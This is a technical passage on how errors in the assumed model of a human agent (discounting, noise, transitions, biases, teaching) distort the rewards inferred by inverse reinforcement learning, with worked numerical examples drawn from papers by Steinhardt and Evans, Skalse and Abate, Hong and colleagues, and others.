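In the walker's case, the true reward function fits the observed actions as well as its rivals do, but with a misspecified agent model it can fit worse. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

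The log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened, shows how close the contest is. Suppose the learner classifies each day's action as either the dull task or something else. If it thinks the person likes dull work, its best setting gives the task a probability of 0.99 every day. It is nearly right 99 times and badly wrong once:

$$99 \ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 = -0.99 - 4.61 = -5.60$$

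A learner with the right goal and a perfect agent model would give every action a probability near 1 and score close to 0. Now suppose it has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it. If it gives each day's action the probability $p$, it scores $100 \ln p$, which beats −5.60 only if $p$ exceeds about 0.946.

That standard is hard to meet. Suppose the learner knows about day 100 but believes that the person can rest now and then, and so expects one day off in every fifteen. The true goal then scores $100 \ln(14/15) = -6.90$. The false goal scores 1.30 higher, so the record is 3.7 times as probable under the false goal as under the true one. If ten people with similar projects behave the same way, the ratio grows to over 400,000 to 1. The learner will then be almost certain that these people like dull work, and softmax choice implies that they like it $\ln 99 = 4.6$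 units more than anything else they could be doing.

A large change in the inferred goal makes only a small difference to the predictions. Steinhardt and Evans expect this problem to get worse as goals become more distant. In this example, both explanations make the same prediction on all but one day, so the total score depends mainly on small errors unrelated to the goal.

One suggestion is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrate on getting those right. If day 100 counted ten times in the score, the dull-work explanation would score −33.4 at best, compared with −7.5 for the learner that expects too many days off. But it is hard to know which day to pick. An analyst who already suspects that the person is working towards day 100 will give it more weight, but one who has not thought of that goal has no reason to see the day as more than an outlier.

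### Would finer detail reveal the goal?

Steinhardt and Evans consider an objection to their own example, which is that real records contain more than a yes or no for each day. A student preparing for an exam reads the chapters on the syllabus, spends longer on the hard ones and does practice questions as the date approaches. Someone who reads for pleasure would probably do none of this, so a learner that infers the right goal should predict these details better than one that doesn't.

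The objection is stronger than it may seem. To make up a deficit of 1.30 over 100 days, the learner with the right goal needs to gain only 0.013 a day, which means giving the observed details a probability 1.3% higher on average. But the rival explanation can also be made to fit the details. A learner with a flexible enough reward function could infer that the student likes syllabus chapters and, in May, practice questions.

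Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable and reply with a precedent from language modelling, where the task is to predict the next word of a text. Linguists represent a sentence as a parse tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. An n-gram model ignores this structure and predicts each word from the few words before it. When Steinhardt and Evans were writing, the most successful language models essentially treated text as a chain of words. Models built on trees did worse, or at least had not caught on, although one would expect them to predict better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the tree matters mainly in rare sentences with long or nested dependencies, so getting those right hardly improves the average score. Correctly inferring a person's plans might likewise improve the average score too little to beat a simpler explanation.

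The precedent is weaker now than when they wrote this in 2017. Transformers, large neural networks that can take thousands of earlier words into account, now predict text far better than n-gram models do. Long-range patterns did improve the score once a model could learn them. Some transformers also seem to have learned a good deal of grammar on their own. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning reported in 2019 that a simple linear transformation of the internal activity of one transformer, BERT, recovers much of a sentence's parse tree. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a learner might therefore pick up on the hundredth day and everything that leads to it.

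Part of the reply still holds. Nobody gave the winning models a theory of grammar, and researchers had to use labelled parse trees to find the grammar inside them. A very accurate predictor of human behaviour could similarly contain some representation of people's goals, but not in the form of a reward function. In Kim and colleagues' study of pedestrians and drivers, direct imitation predicted people's actions better than every model that inferred rewards. Better prediction also cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by a potential, because they predict every detail equally well.

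### Held-out data and changed circumstances

The usual way to check a fitted model for overfitting is to set aside some of the data and see how well the model predicts them. Brian Ziebart and colleagues did this with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their IRL method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes, according to Rawat and Rust.

Testing on more behavior from the same setting cannot detect either of the problems above. All three explanations of the walker would predict another thousand days with the path open equally well. The learner that wrongly assumes a taste for dull work will score −5.60 again on a new person with a hundred-day project, and will again beat the learner with the right goal.

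Predicting behaviour in changed circumstances is a harder test. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that a short-cut to the goal opens up while the person is doing the boring task. A learner that has inferred that the person likes the task will predict that they carry on with it, but they would take the short-cut. Misspecification is therefore also a problem for people who care only about predicting behaviour.

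In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They inferred a reward function from demonstrations by an ant with four working legs, then disabled two of the legs. Rawat and Rust report that an ant trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) failed completely. With the reward function inferred by Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial IRL, the ant developed a new, crawling gait.

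GAIL trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's and rewards the imitator for fooling it. The network's output depends on how often the expert visits each state, and this depends on the body the expert had, so the resulting reward is tied to four working legs. Adversarial IRL splits the score that the network gives each step into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

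Here $h$ is a potential that can capture whatever depends on the old body, and the learner keeps only $g$. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the learner restricts $g$ to depend only on the state too.

These are strong conditions, and the walker's case shows the effect of the last two. Setting off and staying in both start from home, so a reward that depends only on the state cannot favour one over the other. The learner has to put the reward further along the path, at the gate, and will predict that the walker loses interest after the landslide. This is correct if the walker wanted the viewpoint, but if the walker just likes getting out of the house, the restriction makes the learner infer a goal that does not exist. The data fit equally well in both cases, so the learner's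 assumption determines which goal it infers.

Fu and colleagues used demonstrations from a simulated ant, so their test provides little evidence about what happens when the agent model is wrong, as it usually will be with people.

Predicting someone's actions well in every circumstance might still not be enough to identify what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his actions in a wide range of situations, but an AI system meant to help him should probably not offer him cigarettes. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction and their sense of what others care about, and this knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption. Steinhardt and Evans conclude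 that standard IRL would not infer Bob's true values even from an endless series of random hypothetical situations.

Whether Bob would ever act differently depends on which situations we consider. If no situation would lead him to, one could argue that it is unclear what it means to say that he doesn't value smoking. But some authors have proposed that choices people make after long reflection, or after trying the alternatives, are a better guide to their values than everyday choices. If Bob would give up smoking after a year of careful thought, then he would act differently in at least one situation, but a learner is unlikely to discover this by varying prices and treatments.

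### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

A learner often does not need to find the true reward function. If every reward function that fits the data makes the same prediction about the effect of a change, the learner can use any of them, and economists call the prediction identified. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out when this happens for almost any change to the agent's situation. Their condition depends on the transitions and on the change itself, so an analyst can usually check it without estimating any rewards.

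| Change to the agent's situation | Do all fitting reward functions predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| An action is no longer available | Yes, if the states and transitions stay the same |
| A reward rises or falls by an amount fixed in advance | Yes |
| All rewards grow by the same factor | Yes |
| Some rewards change by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| One group of agents gets another group's rewards | No, except in special cases |
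| Actions lead to different states than before | Generally not |

The difference between a fixed subsidy and a percentage subsidy matters. Suppose a shipping firm can buy a ship for 5, earn 2 with it a step later and then, in a rising market, sell it for 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering the market is worth $-5 + 0.9 \times 8 = 2.2$, so the firm enters 90% of the time. Resale prices are hard to obtain, and analysts commonly set them to zero. An analyst who does this can explain the 90% entry rate only by inferring an entry cost of −0.4, as if the firm were paid to enter.

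If the government gives each entrant a flat subsidy of 1, entering is worth 3.2. The analyst also calculates 3.2 and correctly predicts an entry rate of 96%. If the government instead pays half the cost of entry, the true rate rises to 99%. The analyst halves an estimated cost of −0.4, which makes entry look less attractive, and predicts a fall to 88%. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found in a more detailed simulation that such a mistake can reverse the predicted effect of a subsidy.

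Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found the problem in a model of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. The original model set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. They used land resale prices to help estimate these costs and rejected the zero values, although the test relies on further assumptions about the land market. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

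The result about removing an action looks surprising after the walker's landslide, which also took something away. To compare the two, suppose that at the gate the walker can either turn back, which is worth 0, or go on to the viewpoint. A walker who values the viewpoint at 1 sets off 77% of the time and goes on from the gate 73% of the time. Shaped rewards of 0.9 for setting off, 0 for going on and −1 for turning back give the same behaviour. If a fence closes the way on from the gate, the walker can only turn back. Setting off is then worth 0 under the original rewards and $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$ under the shaped ones, so both predict that the walker sets off 50% of the time. They agree because the walker still reaches the gate, where the discounted −1 for turning back cancels the 0.9 for setting off.

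Van der Laan and colleagues show that even the log-probability reward gives the right prediction when an option disappears in this way. It is also enough for comparing policies. Under all three reward functions in the first table, the walker would be better off by 0.9 always setting off than always staying in. The three results no longer match if the path leads somewhere else or the analyst uses another discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5, the reward function based on liking the viewpoint gives a difference of 0.5, while the other two still give 0.9.

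Kalouptsidi and colleagues warn that predicting an agent's behaviour after a change does not always reveal how much better or worse off the agent will be. Suppose all the walker's rewards double. Every reward function that fits predicts that the walker will set off 86% of the time. But one of them adds 5 to both options at home, which changes none of the walker's choices, and a walker with those rewards would gain 5 more from the doubling than a walker without the added 5.

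When a prediction is not identified, an analyst can still report the range of predictions from all the reward functions that fit. In the first version of the walker's case, the rewards for the first and last steps can be any $a$ and $b$ with $a + 0.9b = 0.9$. If the learner assumes only that neither step is unpleasant, $a$ lies between 0 and 0.9, and the rate after the landslide lies between 50% and 71%. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for computing such ranges in large problems under mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs.

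They applied these methods to an earlier study of firms deciding whether to export, which had found that subsidies on export revenue gave the highest return and subsidies on entry costs the lowest. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if what a firm recovers on leaving the export market does not vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising entry might be the best option.

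These guarantees all assume that the agent model is right. The learner that listed two interchangeable bus routes as separate options underestimated how often the commuter would take the bus after one route closed. Removing an action is the safest kind of change in the table, yet every reward function that fitted the commuter's record under that agent model would have led to the same underestimate.

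## How large an error in the reward follows from an error in the agent model

An agent model can be only slightly wrong, for example by listing two interchangeable bus routes as separate options. Some theorems show that a tiny error in the model can reverse an inferred preference, while others show that the error in the reward shrinks as the error in the model shrinks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure the distance between two reward functions.

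### When two reward functions count as close

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) used two standards for comparing reward functions. The first is whether they have the same optimal policies, and the second, which is stricter, is whether they rank all policies in the same order, including bad and randomized ones. Both standards give only a yes or a no, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the distance between reward functions instead.

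The commuter without a taxi service, from the section on action sets, illustrates how the standards differ. The table compares the true rewards with four other reward functions. One of the four was inferred by the learner whose model wrongly included a taxi, and it uses the highest taxi value still plausible under that model.

| Reward function | Bus | Walking | Taxi | Same best option? | Same ranking? | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
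|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 0.41 | 1.41 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Every reward ten times as large | 0 | 4.1 | 14.1 | Yes | Yes | 13.2 | 0 |
| Bus and walking swapped | 0.41 | 0 | 1.41 | Yes | No | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Inferred with an imaginary taxi | 0 | 0.41 | −2.56 | No | No | 3.97 | 0.98 |

The most obvious measure of error, straight-line (Euclidean) distance, is largest for the second row, even though those rewards would lead to exactly the same decisions as the true ones. It can also be tiny when two reward functions disagree about everything. For example, if one person values coffee at 0.01 and another values it at −0.01, their rewards are only 0.02 apart.

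The distance in the last column, called a STARC metric, avoids both problems. It first removes the parts of a reward function that make no difference to the ranking of policies. To do this, it takes all the reward functions that differ from $r$ only in such parts and picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, $\bar r$. For the commuter's daily choice, this means subtracting the average of the three rewards from each of them. It then divides by the length, so that scale no longer matters, and halves the straight-line distance between the results:

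$$d(r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{2} \left\| \frac{\bar r_1}{\|\bar r_1\|} - \frac{\bar r_2}{\|\bar r_2\|} \right\|$$

If $\bar r$ is zero, the division is skipped. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Any reward function that expresses a preference is 0.5 away from complete indifference. Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the approximate distance between two unrelated (orthogonal) reward functions, but their formula gives 0.71.

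The main argument for this measure is that it bounds the harm a wrong reward function can do. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst possible loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that a large loss is possible.

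### Which wrong models still give the right reward

Skalse and Abate consider a learner with unlimited data. The agent turns its reward function $r$ into a policy $g(r)$. The learner assumes a different rule, $f$, and picks a reward function $\hat r$ that reproduces the observed policy, so that $f(\hat r) = g(r)$. They call $f$ robust to $g$ if $\hat r$ is always equivalent to $r$, which can mean that both have the same best policies or that both rank all policies the same way. They also require that the learner would find an equivalent reward function if its model were right, and that its model can produce any policy the agent might follow.

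The last requirement means that the wrong model always fits the data perfectly, so the results concern mistakes that a learner could not detect by checking its predictions against more of the same data.

The proofs rely mainly on a short lemma, which states that the model is robust only if the agent behaves exactly as the model predicts for an agent with an equivalent reward function. One can therefore find the harmless mistakes by listing every change to a reward function that preserves equivalence and working out how each would change the behaviour the model predicts.

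Only three kinds of change to the reward preserve the ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping transfers reward between steps, as described in the previous section. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Other changes fail because a policy's total reward is a sum of individual rewards, weighted by how often and how late the policy collects them. Two such sums rank all policies in the same order only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

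| What the learner assumes | When it still finds the right best policies | When it still finds the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | Never | Never |
| Softmax, with later choices treated as perfect | The agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The agent is softmax with a different noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The agent follows the same model with a different weight on randomness |

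Under the optimality model, the agent's record shows only which actions are best in each state. Any departure from optimal behaviour that the learner can still fit therefore leads it to infer the wrong set of best actions. Even when the agent is optimal, the learner cannot recover the ranking of policies. With two actions, each state has only three possible records (the first action is best, the second is best, or they tie), but there are infinitely many possible rankings. Skalse and Abate's joint treatment adds one exception, an environment with a single state and two actions.

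The softmax model is much more robust to errors when identifying the best policies. It always gives the highest value to the action the agent takes most often, so it identifies the best action whenever the agent favours that action, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. It is less robust when inferring the ranking. Suppose an agent with noise $\sigma = 1$ has three options worth 2, 1 and 0, but picks at random one time in five because its attention lapses. It then chooses them 60%, 26% and 14% of the time. A learner whose model omits the lapses infers values of 1.46, 0.64 and 0.

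The inferred order is right, but the middle option is now worth 44% as much as the best one instead of 50%. A policy that takes the best option 47% of the time and the worst one otherwise is slightly worse than always taking the middle option under the true values (0.94 against 1), but slightly better under the inferred values (0.69 against 0.64). Only a change in the noise level scales all the differences by the same factor and so preserves the whole ranking of policies.

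Maximum causal entropy and softmax choice are both standard models and look similar, but they are not interchangeable. An agent that maximises causal entropy values having many options, so the action it takes most often may not be the best one. Suppose that one street has a single café worth 1, another has three cafés worth 0.5 each, and there is no discounting. With $\sigma = 1$, the second street is worth $0.5 + \ln 3 = 1.60$ to such an agent, so it goes there 65% of the time. A learner that uses the softmax model, and knows that the good café is worth 1, infers that each of the other three is worth 1.60. It therefore wrongly concludes that the best policy is to go to the second street.

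In their joint treatment, Skalse and Abate ask whether better models of people could be robust to more kinds of mistake. They give a reason to expect most sensible models to share the tolerance for a wrong noise level. Suppose multiplying all the rewards in a model by a positive number never changes behaviour, and small changes to the rewards never make behaviour jump. Shrinking any reward function towards zero then leaves the policy unchanged, so every reward function must produce the same policy as having no preferences at all. A useful model without jumps must therefore respond to the scale of the rewards, and a learner can mistake a difference in scale for a difference in noise.

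This tolerance depends on the learner not knowing any of the rewards in advance. If the learner knows that the walk to the café has a reward of −1 and assumes twice the true amount of noise, the whole error goes into its estimate of the coffee's value. The visitor who set out 80% of the time, believing the café was open with probability 0.9, valued coffee at 2.65. With $\sigma = 2$, the learner infers 4.19. It would then recommend walking to a café that is open 30% of the time, although the walk has an expected value of −0.20 to this visitor.

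### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the conditions in the table allow for a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved this for every agent model in which potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, provided that the agent's actions affect where it ends up. Their later paper showed that, however small the error in the discount factor, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can be at least 0.5. They had previously expected an almost correct discount factor to give a similar reward function.

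For example, the walker from the previous section reaches the viewpoint one step after setting off. The walker's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. If the viewpoint is worth 1 and the learner knows that the first step is worth nothing, it infers a value of $0.9/0.89 \approx 1.01$, an error of about 1%.

Suppose instead that the first step has a reward of $-90$ and the viewpoint a reward of $101$. Setting off is still worth $-90 + 0.9 \times 101 = 0.9$, and the walker sets off just as often. But at a discount factor of 0.89, the same rewards give $-90 + 0.89 \times 101 = -0.11$, so staying in looks better. Because the two large rewards nearly cancel, a small change in the discount factor is enough to change the sign of the value of setting off.

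The proof generalises this using potential-based shaping. The rewards that shaping adds cancel out at only one discount factor. At any other, they leave a remainder, which we can make as large as we like by scaling up the potential. We can therefore find two reward functions that produce the same behaviour at one discount factor but rank policies in opposite orders at another.

Comparing the true and inferred rewards requires a discount factor, which cannot match both the agent's and the learner's when those differ. If the chosen factor differs from the agent's, two agents whose rewards give opposite rankings can behave identically. The learner infers the same reward for both, and because their true rewards are a distance of 1 apart, the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. If the chosen factor differs from the learner's, the learner's model allows opposite reward functions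 for the same behaviour, and the learner can pick the wrong one whatever the data.

The theorem holds for errors of any size, but the smaller the error, the stranger the reward must be. The table shows how large the loan must be before the wrong discount factor reverses the value of setting off for the walker who values the viewpoint at 1.

| Discount factor assumed instead of 0.9 | Smallest loan that reverses the value of setting off |
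|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.89 | 89 |
| 0.899 | 899 |

With a loan of 899, the walker would lose about 809 units on the first step and gain 900 at the viewpoint, which would be unusual. But large losses followed by large gains are not rare. For a choice with this structure, such as getting a degree or having a knee operation, a small error in the assumed patience could change whether we infer that the agent thinks it worthwhile. For the student from the section on planning horizons, however, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 raises the inferred reward only from 2.87 to 3.21.

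Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out strange rewards in advance can remove the problem. If exactly one transition in the environment carries a reward, for example, a wrong discount factor does not affect which policies are best. This is only slightly reassuring, because the discount factor has no influence on the best policy in that case. For richer problems, they suggest excluding the pairs of reward functions that cause the problem, but the modeller would have to be sure of not excluding the true reward function.

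### Slightly wrong transition probabilities

A similar result holds for transition probabilities, even if only one is wrong. Suppose a ferry lands its passengers at the north or south pier with equal probability. A passenger loses 99 by landing at the north pier and gains 101 by landing at the south, so the trip is worth 1 on average. If the learner believes that the ferry lands at the north pier 51% of the time, the same rewards make the trip worth −1 on average.

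The proof here redistributes reward between the two piers. At even odds, behaviour depends only on the average of the two rewards, so the rewards can change in many ways without affecting behaviour, as long as that average stays the same. At any other odds, these changes can give the average any value. A learner that sees behaviour under one set of probabilities therefore cannot be certain of the action's value under another.

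Larger mistakes about transitions can cause large errors in the reward even without extreme reward values. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. On slippery ground, a step to the right has an equal chance of going straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function might give 1 for any movement to the right. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the opposite values for moving left. On slippery ground, both give an average reward of 1 for stepping right, so they produce the same behaviour. On firm ground, where the agent always goes where it intends to, moving right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

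Many methods let the reward depend only on the state and the action, which rules out rewards that depend on the next state. This does not solve the problem completely, because potential-based shaping can still use the transition probabilities to calculate the expected potential of the next state. Skalse and Abate extend the result to every policy that can be calculated from the optimal action values, so making the pattern of error more realistic does not help if the agent still derives its choices from those values.

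### Small deviations in behaviour

People never behave exactly as a model predicts, even one with the right discount factor and transitions. Skalse and Abate ask whether the error in the inferred reward must be small when the agent's policy differs only slightly from the predicted policy. They prove that this is true exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They also prove that a model lacks this property, at any useful level of accuracy, if its policy changes continuously with the reward function and it allows all reward functions of some fixed length.

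This happens because people with opposite preferences behave almost identically if those preferences are weak. With $\sigma = 1$, someone who values a coffee at 0.01 buys it 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at −0.01 buys it 49.75% of the time. A deviation of half a percentage point is enough for a learner to confuse the two, although the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. A learner with a correct model can also confuse them if it has too little data. Estimating a rate near 50% to within a quarter of a percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 154,000 observations.

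Ignoring very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers and still express a weak preference. If the walker gains 90.01 from the first step and loses 100 at the viewpoint, setting off is worth only 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.9. The relevant quantity is the strength of the preference after removing the parts of the reward that cancel. If this strength is known to be neither very small nor very large compared with the noise, then under the softmax model a small enough deviation can cause only a small error. The theorem does not apply to such a restricted set of rewards.

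The measure also makes errors about weak preferences look more serious than they are. Someone who values coffee at 0.01 and never gets it loses almost nothing, but the STARC distance ignores scale, so getting the sign of this preference wrong counts as a complete reversal. That is reasonable if no other preference is at stake, since a powerful optimiser could go a very long way in the wrong direction. It would be less reasonable if the person also had stronger preferences that the learner inferred correctly, but then the distance would be small.

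### When the error is bounded

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan also found, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023), that a small bias in behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary designs the bias. But they identified assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model.

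A small bias can cause a large error in the inferred reward when the agent's choices are almost certain. If one option is worth 5 units more than another, an agent that follows the softmax model with $\sigma = 1$ takes it 99.3% of the time. If the real agent takes it 99.9% of the time, a learner that assumes this model infers a difference of 6.9, and at 99.9999% it infers 13.8. Behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point in both cases, but the error in the reward grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

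The central assumption behind the linear bound is strong log-concavity. The log-likelihood, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount $m$. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average log-likelihood, $\theta^*$ the true reward parameters and $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones. As in the first section, $g$ is the agent's real behaviour and $f_\theta$ is the behaviour that the model predicts. Then

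$$\frac{m}{2}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) \;\leq\; D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f_{\theta^*})$$

The first inequality holds because a sharply curved function drops quickly away from its peak, so true parameters far from the fitted ones would fit the data much worse. The second holds because no parameters can fit the data better than the real behaviour itself, so the true parameters fit worse than the best ones by at most the divergence between the real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts from the true parameters. This divergence is the error in the model, and the squared error in the reward is therefore at most $2/m$ times as large.

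Suppose one option is worth 1 unit more than another. The model predicts that the agent takes the better option 73.1% of the time, but the agent takes it 76% of the time. The learner therefore infers a difference of 1.153, an error of 0.153. For two options, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. Over this range the curvature is at least 0.18, which gives a bound of 0.155 on the error. If the agent takes one option 99.9% of the time, the curvature is only 0.001 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

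Strong log-concavity also requires a single best-fitting reward function. If every state and action has its own reward, potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the likelihood, so the log-likelihood is flat in some directions and $m$ is zero. The assumption can hold when the reward depends on a few features whose effects the data can separate, and when the agent is never too predictable. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. They also object to measuring the error by straight-line distance, for the reasons given earlier.

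Hong and colleagues tested their theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, with both simulated and human data, and report that the results support it. But a person's true reward function can't be observed directly. A test on human data can show that a better model changes the inferred reward in the expected direction, but to judge accuracy, researchers have to supply the standard, usually by giving people a task with a stated goal.

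### Treating a bias as noise

People's mistakes are often systematic, but a learner that assumes softmax choice treats them as random. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied the effect of this assumption in *Human irrationality* (2021). They simulated a range of biases by changing the equation an agent uses to calculate the value of its actions, then compared what different learners could infer from the agent's behaviour. A learner that assumed a biased agent was merely noisy did much worse than one that modelled the bias correctly. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

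A choice between an apple and a cake shows how evidence can be worse than no evidence. The agent values the cake ten times as much as the apple, but it is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5 per step. The cake is between one and ten steps further away than the apple. When the cake is at most three steps further, the agent chooses it, because its discounted value is at least $10/8 = 1.25$ times that of the apple. At four steps the ratio falls to $10/16 \approx 0.63$, and the agent takes the apple. Over the ten distances, it chooses the cake three times and the apple seven times.

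A learner that assumes the agent is patient but noisy infers that the apple is worth $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$ units more than the cake. If it had to bring the agent one of them, it would always bring the apple, whereas a learner that had no data and chose at random would be right half the time.

If the learner knows the agent's discount factor, it can infer from the same choices that the cake is worth between 8 and 16 times as much as the apple, because the agent accepts a delay of three steps but not four. A perfectly patient and rational agent would have gone for the cake at every distance, so the learner could have inferred only that it preferred the cake. In simulations, Chan and colleagues also found that a biased agent can reveal more about its rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided that the learner models the bias correctly. Similarly, the emergency doctors' decisions under uncertainty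 revealed a trade-off that decisions with perfect information would have hidden.

The extra information makes an accurate model more important. From the same choices, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.6 would infer that the cake is worth between 4.6 and 7.7 times as much as the apple. This narrow range excludes the true value of 10, though it is still much closer to the truth than the conclusion that the agent prefers apples. Skalse and Abate similarly report that Chan and colleagues found large errors from wrong models and smaller errors when the models were less wrong.

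These results come from simulated agents, so the learner could be given the correct model. They show the value of knowing an agent's biases exactly, which may be far greater than the value of knowing them roughly.

### People who teach

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may choose actions that make their preferences clear, even if other actions would suit them just as well. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan call such a person pedagogic, and call someone who just acts on their preferences literal. Their paper *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines what happens when the learner mistakes one for the other.

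Suppose that half of all people like only coffee, and the other half like coffee and cake. A stall sells coffee, and a café sells both. Cake lovers always go to the café. People who like only coffee don't mind where they go, so literal ones go to each place half the time, while pedagogic ones always go to the stall to avoid a misunderstanding. After watching a person choose, the learner can bring them a cake. The learner gains 1 unit if the person likes cake and loses 3 if they don't.

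If the learner assumes that people are literal and sees someone at the café, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to that person liking cake. Bringing a cake then has an expected value of $2/3 - 3/3 = -1/3$, so the learner does nothing. If it assumes that people are pedagogic, it is certain that anyone at the café likes cake, so it brings one. The average results per person are as follows.

| | Learner assumes literal | Learner assumes pedagogic |
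|---|---|---|
| People are literal | 0 | −0.25 |
| People are pedagogic | 0 | 0.50 |

Assuming that people teach brings a larger gain when it is true but a loss when it is false. Milli and Dragan proved that the literal assumption, that people are behaving ordinarily rather than teaching, is more robust whenever the person and the learner want the same outcome. A person who teaches well chooses actions that help a literal learner at least as much as ordinary behaviour would, so wrongly assuming that the person is literal does no harm compared with the case where both are literal. A literal learner already makes the best use of ordinary behaviour, so a learner that mistakes that behaviour for teaching can do no better.

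Experiments with human data also supported this and showed how sensitive the pedagogic assumption is. People who try to teach may not do it the way a formal model predicts. But the proof only compares how bad the two mistakes are, not how often each one occurs. In the example, a learner that thinks the probability that people are teaching is above one third does better on average by assuming that they are.

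Guarantees are generally hard to obtain with a wrong model. The result is an exception because a teacher adjusts to the learner, while someone with a wrong belief or a short planning horizon has no reason to make their mistakes easy to interpret.

### Why the theorems and experiments seem to conflict

Both theory and experiments show that a wrong model of the agent can produce very wrong rewards, but the results for small mistakes seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues give a bound on the reward error that is linear in the model error, and Chan and colleagues saw reward errors fall as models improved. Skalse and Abate, however, proved that a mistake about discounting or transitions, however small, can lead to a large error in the reward.

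The size of an error in the inferred reward depends on how it is measured. Suppose the walker has a discount factor of 0.9 and receives a reward of −90 for the first step and 101 for reaching the viewpoint. A learner that knows the reward for the first step but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers that the viewpoint is worth 102.1. This error is about 1% by straight-line distance. At a discount factor of 0.9, setting off is optimal under both the true and the inferred rewards, so the STARC distance between them is 0. At 0.89, staying in is optimal under the true rewards and setting off is optimal under the inferred ones, so the distance is 1.

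Which of them matters depends on how someone will use the reward function. A machine that plans with the inferred rewards and the same discount factor of 0.89 will set off, as the walker wants, because the two mistakes cancel. They cancel more generally whenever the softmax model reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. The action that looks best under the inferred rewards and the learner's assumptions is then the one the agent takes most often, which for a softmax agent is also the action it judges best. STARC distance does not account for this cancellation, because it compares the two reward functions using a single discount factor and a single set of transition probabilities.

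The mistakes stop cancelling if an engineer later corrects the discount factor but keeps the old rewards, or if the path leads somewhere new. The error in the rewards then affects what the machine does. The theorems are therefore most worrying for someone who wants to learn a person's values in one setting and act on them in another.

Much of the remaining difference between these results comes from how strong their assumptions are. The theorems about discounting and transitions allow any reward function, and a single counterexample is enough for a model to fail. The linear bound excludes the directions in which rewards can change without affecting behaviour, and the simulations use rewards chosen for a sensible task. For a fixed reward function, a small change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities changes a policy's value only slightly, in proportion to the size of the largest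 rewards. Small errors become serious when large rewards nearly cancel or when the agent is almost indifferent between its options.

A more informative result would give the probability of a large error for a realistic range of people and tasks. Skalse and Abate explain how their framework could provide such a result. If the true reward function very probably belongs to some restricted set, such as the simple reward functions, and the learner also chooses its answer from that set, then a guarantee for the set holds with the same high probability. They leave open which restrictions would be enough and whether people's preferences satisfy them.

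## Learning the agent model together with the reward

A learner can infer the agent's discount factor or beliefs from the same behaviour it uses to infer the reward, instead of fixing them in advance. This works when the candidate agent models include one close to the truth, but someone still has to choose those candidates.

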